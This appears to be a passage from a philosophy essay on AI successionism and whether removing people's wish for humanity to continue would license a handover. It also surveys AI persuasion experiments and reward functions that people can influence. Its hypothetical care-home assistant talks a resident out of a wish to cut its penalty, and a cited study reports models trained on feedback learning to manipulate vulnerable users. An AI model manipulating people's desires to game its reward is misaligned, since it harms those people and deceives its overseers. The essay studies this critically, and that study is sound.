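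Knutsson expects a similar result for prioritarianism, which gives extra weight to benefits for those who are worse off. A theory that also values beauty and courage might still approve if a courageous person replaced the world with a happier and more beautiful one. Some utilitarians welcome the prospect of replacement. The Swedish philosopher Torbjörn Tännsjö has imagined a starry sky in which "each light that twinkles towards you is a blissful robot". He writes about people stepping down in favour of such beings, though, not about people being killed.

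Knutsson points out that killing everyone could still be the right act under utilitarianism, even though a utilitarian could say that moral people will develop a disposition never to do it, because such dispositions have the best results. He also defends the negative view more directly, arguing that killing to prevent harm, as when a police officer shoots someone who is about to attack the public, seems less objectionable than killing to create happiness. This argument helps the planners no more than the comparison with a quarantine did, because the officer also protects people who will exist anyway.

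The reply mainly compares theories that judge acts by their results. If it succeeds, people choosing among those theories cannot reject the negative ones just because they might imply that we should end humanity. This does not make that conclusion acceptable, and it does not affect the position of those who think people have rights that such results cannot override.

Knutsson also argues that AI would be a poor tool for anyone who mainly wants to prevent bad things, because an AI that wiped out humanity might spread beyond Earth to pursue its goals and create vast numbers of sentient beings, many of whom could suffer. Those beings could have frustrated desires too. In the example of the hundred, the AI successors have no frustrated desires, but if they had more than 300, even the planners' most thorough scheme would rank below survival.

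### Counting only the desires people have

On preference-affecting views, as on Barry's, creating a new desire and satisfying it has no value in itself, so planners gain nothing by implanting wishes. St. Jules develops these views by analogy with views about population on which it is good to make people happy but not to create additional happy people. Whether the planners may remove people's wish for humanity to continue depends on which desires count as ones that people have.

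If only present desires count, the whole scheme is bad for the hundred before they drink the drugged water, because they want humanity to continue. By the next morning they no longer want this, so the view supports an objection to drugging them but not to going ahead with the handover afterwards. The view also has trouble explaining ordinary prudence because, as Dietz observes, saving money can be good for people who will want it later, even if they do not care about this now.

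We could instead count only desires that will exist whatever the planners decide. This excludes the implanted wish, but it may also exclude the continuation wish, because the planners determine whether people still have it in the fortieth year. The continuation wish counts only if it is enough that people have it for the first ten years. But then a wish can count after people have lost it, which premise 2 denies.

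Another option, actualism, is to judge every outcome by the desires people actually turn out to have. If the planners leave the hundred alone, the continuation wish is actual, and the handover would have been bad for them even if a drug had first made them indifferent. But if the planners go ahead, and lost wishes do not count, the hundred have no desire that counts in favour of survival. Either decision looks acceptable once the planners have made it. St. Jules, who favours views close to this one, concedes that some of them allow replacement, because each outcome can be the best one by the standards of the people in it.

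Dietz raises a different problem for actualism. If a hypnotist makes a woman want *The Song of Roland* and buys it for her, actualism implies that the purchase would have benefited her just as much if he had never made her want the book. The philosopher Eden Lin has pointed out a more extreme version, in which someone might count as well off in a world that frustrated every desire she had there, because it satisfied the desires she has in the actual world.

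St. Jules also argues that a preference-affecting view can lead back to antifrustrationism. Kate could have a satisfied wish for a red tree, a frustrated wish for one, or no such wish. A preference-affecting view allows the first and the last, but not leaving her frustrated when she could be satisfied. If permissible options are always better than impermissible ones, and the ranking of two options never depends on what else is available, then having no wish is always better than having a frustrated one, and having a satisfied wish is no better than having none. This is Fehige's view. Avoiding this conclusion requires letting the ranking of two outcomes depend on the alternatives.

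A compromise would count the good of new satisfied desires but give extra weight to existing ones. Planners would then need a large gain, rather than just any gain, to justify replacing what people want. St. Jules thinks this still imposes too much on people. But a fully preference-affecting view also has a drawback for anyone who hopes humanity will survive, because it gives no weight to the good lives future people would have. Once nobody wanted humanity to continue, the view would offer little reason for it to do so.

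### Neither better nor equally good

Dietz lists Toby Handfield with Fehige as a defender of antifrustrationism, but their views differ. Handfield (2011) argues in *Absent Desires* that, other things being equal, having a satisfied desire is incommensurate with not having the desire at all, meaning that neither is better and they are not equally good. Choosing a career can be like this. If a woman cannot say whether she would have a better life as a cellist or as a surgeon, a slightly higher salary for surgeons probably won't settle the matter, though it would if the two lives were equally good.

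On this view premise 1 is still true, because a satisfied desire is no better than no desire. But the four-premise argument relies on reading "no better" to mean that having no desire is at least as good. If the two are incommensurate, a world where people have lost the wish for humanity to continue is not at least as good as one where that wish is fulfilled, so premise 4 does not show that the planners may remove the wish.

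A successionist could repair the argument by changing premise 4 to say that an act is permissible if no alternative has a better outcome. This is plausible, since surely the woman may choose either career. Handfield's view would then permit removing the wish, but it would equally permit leaving people alone. It would also give bystanders no reason to intervene. If a friend accidentally swallowed Arneson's pill and stopped loving his family, the view implies that we should on balance be neither glad nor sad for his sake, which seems strange.

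Handfield also argues that his view avoids what the philosopher John Broome calls "greedy neutrality". Neutrality is greedy if adding something that makes a world neither better nor worse can cancel out something bad that comes with it. The later generations bring satisfied desires, which are neutral on this view, and 300 units of frustration. If the neutrality were greedy, the satisfied desires could cancel out the frustration, and survival would not rank below removal. If Handfield is right that it isn't greedy, enough frustration among later generations might still make survival the worse outcome.

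### Olympic dreams and shuffleboard

The views so far all rely on a theory of what is good to protect people's desires. Dorsey (2018), in *Preferences and Prudential Reasons*, looks instead at what people have reason to do. Dietz describes Dorsey's version of Arneson's example, in which a man dreams of Olympic success but will achieve it only in part. A pill would make him want to be competent at shuffleboard instead, which he would easily achieve. Dorsey grants that the pill could leave the man better off overall, but denies that this gives him a reason to take it. In his view, people have a self-interested reason to do something only if it promotes what they want independently of doing it. The man would care about shuffleboard only if he took the pill, so his future success at it gives him no self-interested reason to take it.

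Dietz notes that the rule extends naturally to reasons for helping others. The hundred want humanity to continue independently of anything the planners do, so the planners have a reason to let it continue. A wish the planners could implant gives them no reason not to. On Heathwood's reading, Dorsey also gives past wishes as much weight as present ones. If so, the reason to let humanity continue remains even after the drug has worked, which makes this one of the strongest defences of the hundred that appeal only to their desires.

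But Dietz finds it hard to see how self-interest could favour the option that leaves a person worse off. Dorsey says it would be a "terrible tragedy" to be content with shuffleboard. Dietz replies that if this is a tragedy, the pill presumably makes the man worse off, so the case does not show that reasons can diverge from well-being.

Heathwood (2024), in *From the Perspective of Prudence, Is It Just as Reasonable to Change…*, rejects the rule. He thinks that, as far as self-interest goes, it is just as good to change one's desires to fit the world as to change the world to fit one's desires. In one of his cases, Faith, the pilot who wants to be an astronaut, has no pill to take, but she would come to prefer being a pilot if she thought about the decision a little longer. Dorsey's rule seems to imply that thinking longer would be a mistake, because she would want the pilot's life only if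 she did. The rule doesn't distinguish good ways of changing desires from bad ones, so a philosopher would have the same kind of reason not to lend someone a book that would argue her out of wanting humanity to continue as not to give her a drug with the same effect.

In another of Heathwood's cases, Steven is severely depressed and will live in Fargo, North Dakota, for the rest of his life. Either of two drugs would cure him, but one would also make him prefer cold weather and the other warm weather. He does not now care which he prefers, or whether he will like the climate he lives in. He should obviously take the drug that makes him prefer the cold. But he would want cold weather only if he took that drug, so Dorsey's rule seems unable to explain why he should take it. Kate's case raises the same difficulty, because her frustrated wish for a blue tree would exist only if she took the pill.

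In a more ordinary case, Heathwood describes a man called Riesen, who slightly prefers a white house but would prefer grey if he thought about it longer. Riesen will be happy with either colour, and Heathwood reasonably thinks it does not matter which he chooses. This shows that giving up a preference can be harmless, but Riesen has only just formed his. Heathwood deliberately leaves out long-held desires, because some philosophers think past desires matter in their own right. The hundred have wanted humanity to continue for years, so the example does not show whether losing that wish would be just as harmless for them.

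### A benefit that depends on who is judging

Dietz constructs a further theory to show how much we would have to accept to capture Barry's idea. On this theory, whether satisfying a desire benefits someone depends on whose perspective we take. A desire counts from a given person's perspective only if its existence does not depend on what that person does at the time. The hypnotist therefore cannot claim to benefit the woman by making her want *The Song of Roland* and buying it for her, but the bystander who orders the book can, because she will want it whatever he does.

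The planners likewise get no credit for implanting a wish to be replaced. Removing a wish is a harder case for the theory, because Dietz designed it for desires that somebody might create. The continuation wish already exists, which suggests that the planners have to count it. But whether it will still exist at the handover depends on them. If its existence at the handover is what matters, the planners must disregard the wish because they can remove it, while people without the drug must count it. The theory would then protect people poorly against planners, because their wishes would matter less to those with more power over their minds.

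The theory has odd results even for the cases it was meant to handle. A man's life could go well from his sister's perspective and badly from his neighbour's just because his sister has more influence over what he wants. And if the hundred cannot stop the planners from implanting a wish, the theory implies that the hundred should regard its satisfaction as a benefit, even though the planners may not.

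### Rain forests that nobody wants

All these theories have trouble with removal because they place value in a match between what people want and what happens, and once the wish is gone, there is nothing left to match. *Value Based on Preferences* (Rabinowicz and Österberg, 1996) discusses two interpretations of preference utilitarianism. Jan Österberg defends the satisfaction interpretation, which values the satisfaction of people's preferences. Wlodek Rabinowicz defends an alternative, the object interpretation, which values whatever people prefer. In a shorter article in Swedish, Rabinowicz (1996) explains that only preferences for things for their own sake count, and that everybody's preferences matter, not just one's own.

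Rabinowicz supports his view by imagining someone who takes up other people's points of view. From the inside, people are attracted by the thing they want. The astronomer, for example, wants there to be people in ten thousand years, not merely for a wish to be satisfied.

McNaughton and Garrard (1996) discuss his example of the rain forests. Suppose people want the forests to survive even if nobody cares about them any more. The forests' survival would then be valuable in that situation, although it would satisfy nobody's preference. If the hundred want humanity to continue even if they stop wanting it to, its continuation keeps its value after the drug has worked, and the planners have not made humanity's end any less bad.

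The object interpretation is the clearest defence against extinguishing the wish, but McNaughton and Garrard object that it is no longer a form of utilitarianism. Utilitarians care how well people's lives go, whereas on this interpretation a world could be valuable even if nobody in it wanted anything. Even a world without sentient beings would be valuable if enough people had an unconditional preference for it. Van Roojen (1996) likewise warns that the theory can recommend choices no utilitarian would make, because it judges imaginary people by actual people's preferences instead of by the imaginary people's own.

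It is also unclear whose preferences count as actual once the planners have acted. If they implant a wish for replacement, people will actually have that wish, and the theory may have to count replacement as valuable too. Van Roojen suggests dropping actual preferences from the theory, so that what is valuable in each situation depends on what the people there would prefer under ideal conditions. This makes the theory more like utilitarianism, but it would also let planners with a thorough enough drug change what is valuable.

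The table sets out how each theory treats the planners if they extinguish the wish and then carry out the handover.

| Theory | Does it count against extinguishing the wish? | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Total preference view | Yes, unless new satisfied desires make up for the loss | Any attachment is replaceable |
| Preference-affecting views | Only if the wish counts although people will lose it | No weight for the good lives of future people |
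| Satisfied and absent desires are incommensurate | No, but it denies that removal is just as good | No reason to stop the planners |
| Reasons must be independent of the act | Yes | People can have reason to make themselves worse off |
| Choice-relative theory | Perhaps not from the planners' perspective | Well-being depends on who is judging |
| Object interpretation | Yes, if people want humanity to continue whatever they later want | Things can have value without benefiting anyone |

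An antifrustrationist could borrow from the object interpretation and hold that humanity's end is bad because people wanted humanity to continue, and just as bad if they stopped wanting this before the end. That gives a reason to count lost unconditional wishes in full, and the antifrustrationist could still hold that satisfied desires are worth nothing. But the theory would have to treat some events as bad even though nobody alive at the time wanted them not to happen. Fehige and Wessels might not accept that, because they think morality is essentially about welfare.

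## What AI persuasion can do to people's desires

Hundreds of millions of people talk to chatbots every week. If AI systems could persuade people to stop wanting humanity to continue, planners would not need the hypothetical drug in the water. The wish might also fade without any planners, if AI systems changed what people want as a side effect of trying to please them.

Researchers have tested AI persuasion mostly on political opinions, which are easier to measure than deep wishes and probably easier to change.

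### Nine minutes with a chatbot

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), published in *Science* in December, reports one of the largest experiments on AI persuasion. Nearly 77,000 British adults rated how far they agreed with a political statement, on a scale from 0 to 100. Participants then discussed it with one of 19 language models instructed to argue for one side, and rated the statement again. A control group had no persuasive conversation. The discussions lasted nine minutes on average, and participants typically moved about 9 points further towards the model's side than the control group did.

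The models were most persuasive when they supplied a lot of facts and evidence, which moved people 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for models told only to be as persuasive as they could. Recasting the issue in terms of moral values did worse than that plain instruction. Giving a model information about the person it was talking to added less than one point. *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* (Argyle, Busby and colleagues, 2025) likewise found, in the United States, that tailored messages were not clearly more persuasive than a generic one. These experiments give little support, at least for political opinions, to the common fear that AI will find each person's private weakness.

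Fact-checking rated 81% of the models' claims as accurate overall, but one version of GPT-4o fell from 78% to 62% when told to provide information. The falsehoods do not seem to be what persuaded people, because telling a model to make things up did not make it more convincing. David Rand, one of the researchers, said in Science News' *Chatbots spewing facts, and falsehoods, can sway voters*, "It's not like lies are more compelling than truth." A model that makes as many claims as it can probably just makes more false ones.

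The effects were smaller for a presidential election. *AI chatbots can persuade voters* (Vargiu and Nai, 2025) describes an experiment that Lin and colleagues published in *Nature* the same month. More than 2,300 Americans exchanged three rounds of messages with a model that supported either Kamala Harris or Donald Trump in 2024. Support for the model's candidate rose by 2 or 3 points out of 100, and about a third of the increase remained a month later. Political advertising usually shifts votes by less than one point. According to Science in Poland, when the conversation was about policy, the pro-Trump model moved likely Harris voters 2.3 points toward Trump, and the pro-Harris model moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points toward Harris.

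In Canada and Poland, the shifts often reached 10 points. Rand suggests in 404 Media's *Scientists Are Increasingly Worried AI Will Sway Elections* that Americans already knew a great deal about both candidates. If that is right, opinions about humanity's future could be easy to move, since most people have heard few arguments about it. But a mother's wish for humanity to continue rests on her love for her daughter, which she has had for years and did not get from an argument. People with firm views may also resist. *A Crowdsourced Study of ChatBot Influence in Value-Driven Decision Making Scenarios* (2025), which had 336 participants, found that those with more extreme views sometimes dug in when a chatbot disagreed with them.

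### Debaters, canvassers and a charity

Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, compared AI with skilled human persuaders who had a financial stake in the result. Nearly 7,000 people took part in about 19,000 text conversations, without being told whether their partner was human. Three of the four experiments measured how far the conversations shifted opinions on British policy, compared with a non-political chat.

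| Persuader | Average shift in opinion, in points |
|---|---|
| Ordinary members of the public | 4.7 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 |
| Winners of a persuasion tournament | 7.2 |
| Elite debaters, including four world champions | 8.3 |
| The same debaters after coaching | 9.7 |
| AI | About 13 |

The debaters chose the issues and prepared for hours. In coaching, they practised against the AI that had beaten them and saw what it would have written in their place. They still lost, apparently because they could not type fast enough. The AI's replies averaged 294 words and arrived within a second, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54 words. When the researchers limited the AI to human length and speed, its lead over the coached debaters disappeared.

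Participants were poor judges of whether what they read was accurate. Inaccurate claims correlated with persuasion about as strongly as accurate ones, and the share of false claims in a conversation barely correlated with whether people thought their partner had made things up.

AI also persuaded people to give a little more money. In the fourth experiment, participants could give some of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Canvassers from a firm that used to raise money for the charity increased the average gift by about 7 pence, while AI increased it by 21 pence.

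These effects mostly wore off. The researchers contacted participants again in September 2026, five to ten months after the conversations about policy. Among those who replied, AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. The human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, which is too small to distinguish from zero. The effect on donations was undetectable after four and a half months.

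Suppose, for illustration, that one conversation weakened the continuation wish by the same percentages. In the example of the hundred people, the wish's combined strength would drop from 500 to about 435, then recover to about 490 within a year. A handover would still frustrate nearly all of it. But averages can hide large changes in a few people. Of the participants who initially opposed the policy, 48% supported it after talking to AI, compared with between 24% and 34% after talking to the different human persuaders. A system that people consult every day for years also has many more chances to persuade them than one that talks to them for 15 minutes. It is not yet known whether the effects of repeated conversations add up.

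### From opinions to wishes

Moral judgements may be closer to deep wishes than opinions about housing or taxes are. Teng, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values*, had 53 people in Hong Kong rate how immoral various acts were, such as a manager promoting a relative who does poor work. For four of the cases, each participant then talked with a chatbot that tried to change the rating, and for four others, with one that talked about something else. Where the chatbot argued for leniency, the average rating fell from 7.5 to 7.0 on a nine-point scale, and was 6.8 two weeks later. Where it argued for strictness, the average rose from 3.2 to 4.4, and was 4.7 two weeks later. Ratings of the other cases hardly changed.

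The paper's title overstates this result. Someone who comes to think nepotism slightly less wrong has not necessarily changed her values, and the effects on how severely participants would punish the acts were weak and inconsistent. The chatbot also pushed high ratings down and low ratings up, but extreme answers tend to move toward the middle anyway when people answer twice. Teng and colleagues report further analyses that rule out this explanation, but the study had so few participants that the result needs repeating.

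Other studies measure what people want from AI itself. In *AI emotional support is better only when chosen* (2026), participants said whether they would rather discuss an emotional experience with a chatbot or a human, then talked to one of them for five minutes. Talking to a chatbot shifted preferences even among people who had not chosen it. *Does My Chatbot Have an Agenda?* (2026) followed 22 people who chatted with an AI companion called Day for a month. Their average openness to friendship with an AI rose from 2.73 to 3.05, but a change this small in so few people could easily be chance. Three people went from disagreeing that such friendship was possible to agreeing, while two who had disagreed came to disagree strongly.

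None of these experiments measured whether participants wanted humanity to continue, or was designed to stop them wanting it. A chatbot might also persuade someone to agree on a questionnaire that AI successors deserve the future, but she could still have the wish in Fehige's sense and be horrified when she pictured a world without children. To show that AI had removed her wish, a researcher would have to find that the horror had gone too and did not come back.

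### When changing a wish is cheaper than granting it

The models in these experiments had instructions to persuade. An AI system might also change people's desires because its training rewarded the result.

Suppose a care home trains an AI assistant to keep its residents' frustration low without using much staff time. One resident wants to visit the sea every month. If nobody takes her, her frustration over the year adds 60 to the assistant's penalty. Taking her would use 40 hours of staff time, which would add 40. A few friendly conversations about how cold and tiring the beach is would add only 3, and afterwards she would no longer want to go.

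| What the assistant does | Frustration | Cost | Total penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arranges the trips | 0 | 40 | 40 |
| Talks her out of wanting them | 0 | 3 | 3 |

Training that favours low penalties will favour the second option, even if the assistant doesn't dislike the sea or want power over anyone. This is true even if the conversations often fail. If they fail with probability *p* and leave her as frustrated as before, the expected penalty is 3 + 60*p*, which is below 40 as long as *p* is less than about 62%.

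The care home could also reward the assistant for satisfying desires. If satisfying her desire for the trips earned 60 points, arranging them would score 20 overall and talking her out of them would score −3. But the assistant might then score even higher by getting her to love something cheap, such as a television programme, and providing plenty of it.

In practice, the care home cannot observe frustration directly, so it would probably count complaints. The assistant could then succeed by making her feel that asking is pointless, even if she still wants to see the sea just as much.

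The wish for humanity to continue could be the hardest wish to fulfill, since it can require that people still exist in ten thousand years. Removing the wish might take a few conversations per person. An AI system would act on this difference only if its training had taught it to influence people and its reward somehow depended on outcomes that far in the future. But a much nearer goal could have a similar effect. For a system rewarded for calming people's fears about AI, making them care less about humanity might be easier than making humanity safe.

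### Eight rules for judging changed preferences

The computer scientist Stuart Russell argued in 2019 that AI systems trained to satisfy people's future preferences would try to make those preferences easier to satisfy. Carroll, Foote, Russell and colleagues (2024) formulated the problem mathematically in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*.

Engineers usually describe an AI system's task by listing the possible states of the world, the actions available, how likely each action is to lead to each new state, and a reward for each step. The system learns to make the total reward as high as possible. Carroll and colleagues add the person's state of mind, θ, which the system's actions can also change. The same step can then have different rewards, depending on which state of mind is used to judge it. If each step *t* is judged by the person's state of mind at the time,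 the system maximises

*R*(θ₀) + *R*(θ₁) + … + *R*(θₙ₋₁)

where *R*(θₜ) is the reward for step *t* as the person then sees it, and *n* is the number of steps.

In their example, Bob does not want an AI system to show him conspiracy theories. If the system shows him some anyway, he becomes a conspiracy theorist and wants more. The first step scores −100 because it is scored using Bob's original desires, and each later step scores 100 once his desires have changed. Over *n* steps, the total is −100 + 100(*n* − 1), compared with 0 for not showing him any. The two options tie at two steps, and changing Bob scores higher with three or more.

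An antifrustrationist would give the new Bob's satisfied desires no value, so the total would stay at −100 and the system would do better to leave him alone. But the care-home assistant would still have its incentive, because it gains by deleting a desire that would otherwise be frustrated. Carroll and colleagues prove a general result that fits both cases. Roughly, suppose a system judges each step by the person's state of mind at that step and plans far enough ahead. If an irreversible change in the person would allow a higher average reward from then on, the system will have an incentive to make it.

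They compare eight rules for deciding which preferences should judge what the system does.

| Rule | Preferences that count | Where it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | Those the person has at each step | Rewards making people easier to please |
| Final reward | Those the person ends up with | Allows any manipulation that people approve of afterwards |
| Initial reward | Those the person starts with | Can lock people into views they would have outgrown |
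| Natural shifts | Those the person would have had without the system | Gives up on helping people to develop further, and can still push them in bad directions |
| Constrained real-time reward | Those at each step, provided the system leaves their development unchanged | Often allows the system to do almost nothing |
| Myopic reward | Those at the present step, ignoring the future | Still rewards quick tricks such as clickbait, and limits what the system can do |
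| Privileged reward | One set that somebody picks as correct | Somebody has to pick it, and pursuing it can still change people for the worse |
| Unambiguous desirability | Every set the person could come to have, each of which must find the result at least as good as inaction | Inaction may be the only option left |

Judging everything by people's initial preferences doesn't prevent manipulation, as an example adapted from Parfit shows. Derek's greatest ambition is to be a poet. An AI assistant could motivate him to become one, but he would then hate it. If his initial preferences are the standard, the assistant should push him into poetry and keep him there, however miserable he is.

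The first two rules could allow planners to remove the hundred people's wish for humanity to continue, because only the people's earlier selves would object. The rule about initial preferences would still count the wish after the drug had removed it, but it would also still count the wish of someone who had given it up for good reasons. The last rule would give the hundred people the most protection. It would forbid a handover if they could ever come to judge it worse than inaction, but it would probably forbid most other large changes for the same reason.

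Carroll and colleagues find no rule that works everywhere, even assuming that designers know exactly what people want and how each action would affect them. They also point out that a case that looks like manipulation can have the same mathematical structure as one that looks like welcome help. The mathematics can therefore show when a system has an incentive to change people, but not whether the change is legitimate.

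Some current training methods resemble the rules that fail. Training a video recommender on clicks is close to real-time reward. Training chatbots on people's ratings of their replies is closer to final reward, which may help to explain why they flatter users. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (2024), Marcus Williams, Carroll and colleagues trained language models on approval from simulated users. Even when only 2% of the users were easy to manipulate, the models learned to identify and manipulate them while behaving well with everyone else.

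### Ideas that make replacement easier to bear

Kulveit's *The Memetics of AI Successionism* (2025) describes another way people could lose the wish for humanity to continue without anyone planning it. Kulveit treats ideas as things that spread, mutate and compete, and asks which ones succeed, whether or not they are true. Ideas that relieve a tension have an advantage, and AI creates several tensions. People who build it want to think of themselves as good, but many know the arguments that it could be disastrous. Others are sad that machines may surpass them at everything they are proud of, or find extinction too dreadful to think about. Most people have also learned to associate technology with progress, and few want to be on the losing side of history.

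The belief that AI *should* replace humanity relieves all of this, because people who hold it can see the engineer as a hero and the loss as progress. They can form the belief by combining ideas already in circulation: familiar complaints about human cruelty, the view that moral concern should extend to new kinds of beings, and the claim that replacement is inevitable. AI systems may spread such ideas too. Chatbots that claim to be conscious can attract loyal users, although companies have reasons to train their models to seem harmless and content.

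Kulveit openly regards successionism as false and dangerous, which makes it tempting to explain the belief by motives instead of arguments. A successionist could similarly say that people fear AI because they enjoy feeling that they know a terrible secret. Neither explanation would show that the belief it explains is false. Kulveit replies that successionism needs a special explanation because it doesn't help people to predict events or cooperate, and hardly any philosophers accept it. That is a reason to look for another cause, but it doesn't show that the cause is relief from distress.

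The account also makes it hard to predict who will become a successionist, because people can relieve the same distress by deciding that the risk is small, thinking about something else, or telling themselves that it is better if responsible companies build AI first. Some enthusiasts may never have felt any distress, because they always assumed that new technology would turn out well. The sharpest conflict, between building AI and fearing it, affects a small group, so the theory is better at explaining why successionism might appeal to engineers than why most of humanity would adopt it. Researchers could test the theory by checking whether people who are more distressed about AI are more likely to become successionists later, and whether their distress then falls.

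If Kulveit is right, the process resembles the fable of the fox who decides that the grapes he can't reach are sour. In that case, many of the people who came to welcome replacement might still, underneath, want humanity to continue.

### A majority in favour

Suppose a poll in 2050 finds that 70% of people favour a handover, after most of them have talked to AI systems every day for years. A successionist would say that people have changed their minds and everyone should respect that. Whether the successionist is right depends partly on how people came to change their minds.

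One could start by comparing people who had little contact with AI to those who had more. If only 20% of the first group favoured a handover and far more of the second did, AI had probably changed many minds, although the groups might differ in other ways. But this would not show how AI had changed them, since good arguments could have produced the same gap.

It would be more revealing to know whether the same systems could have moved people in the opposite direction. In the election experiment, one model moved voters towards Trump and another towards Harris. If AI could just as easily have produced a 70% majority against a handover, the result would mostly reflect what somebody had trained or told it to argue. A defender could point out that two good barristers can each sway a jury that is listening carefully to reasons, which is why juries hear both. The people in the poll would likewise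 need to hear the best case against a handover from an equally capable system, with the false claims on both sides corrected.

Orchinik and Rand (2026), in *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion*, warned some of their 3,208 American participants that language models may be instructed to persuade and may present only one side. The warning cut the models' effect on political attitudes by about half. Also telling participants which side the model would take made no clear difference. *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities* reports a similar pattern when ChatGPT tried to correct misconceptions about economics.

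If a change of mind disappears once people learn who was trying to cause it, the change probably depended on their not knowing. But people are right to trust evidence less when they learn that someone has selected it, so a smaller effect does not prove that the original arguments were bad. A warning also does not remove the effect entirely. Participants in the election experiment knew that the AI would try to persuade them (Nature Asia, 2025), and it still shifted their views.

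Suppose the people in the poll went through all this, waited a year, and voted again. If support fell from 70% to 30%, the first result would have been a poor guide to what they wanted. If it stayed near 70%, they might have changed their minds for good reasons. These tests can expose a dishonest campaign, but a thorough enough change in what people care about would persist through both the tests and informed reflection.

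To detect that kind of change, investigators would have to examine the AI systems as well as the people. Training records showing that the systems earned rewards for making people less attached to humanity, or for reducing complaints by any available means, would be strong evidence of manipulation even if everyone was now content. Investigators would also need measurements of people's wishes from before the systems became widespread, because by 2050 AI might have influenced everyone.

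### Current rules

Since February 2025, the European Union's AI Act has banned AI systems that use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques with the aim or effect of distorting people's behaviour. The ban applies only if the distortion seriously impairs people's ability to make an informed decision and causes, or is likely to cause, significant harm.

The ban applies more clearly to a campaign that tricks people into voting for a handover than to one that slowly makes them indifferent. It covers only cases where people make a decision they would not otherwise have made, and people who merely stop caring may not decide anything. A court would also have to find significant harm. Most people would say the handover was harm enough, but the planners could answer that it frustrated nobody's wishes. The dispute about antifrustrationism would then become a dispute about what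 the law means by harm.

The leading AI companies have their own rules on persuasion. In the constitution it published in January 2026, Anthropic tells its Claude models to influence people's beliefs only by legitimate means, such as evidence and sound arguments. OpenAI tells its models not to steer users to serve an agenda of their own, but in April 2025 it removed persuasion from the severe risks it tracks under its Preparedness Framework. Google DeepMind added harmful manipulation to its own framework in September 2025. Companies can change such policies when they like, and an instruction not to manipulate does little if the training rewards manipulation.

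Vargiu and Nai want regulators to examine how companies train and optimise their models as well as what the models output. They expect future campaign rules to require companies to disclose the goals of any training after the initial stage, and to tell people when they are talking to AI. Disclosing the training goals would help most with the care home's assistant. Its replies might never include a lie or mention politics, and only a record of what it was rewarded for would show why the resident had stopped asking to see the sea.
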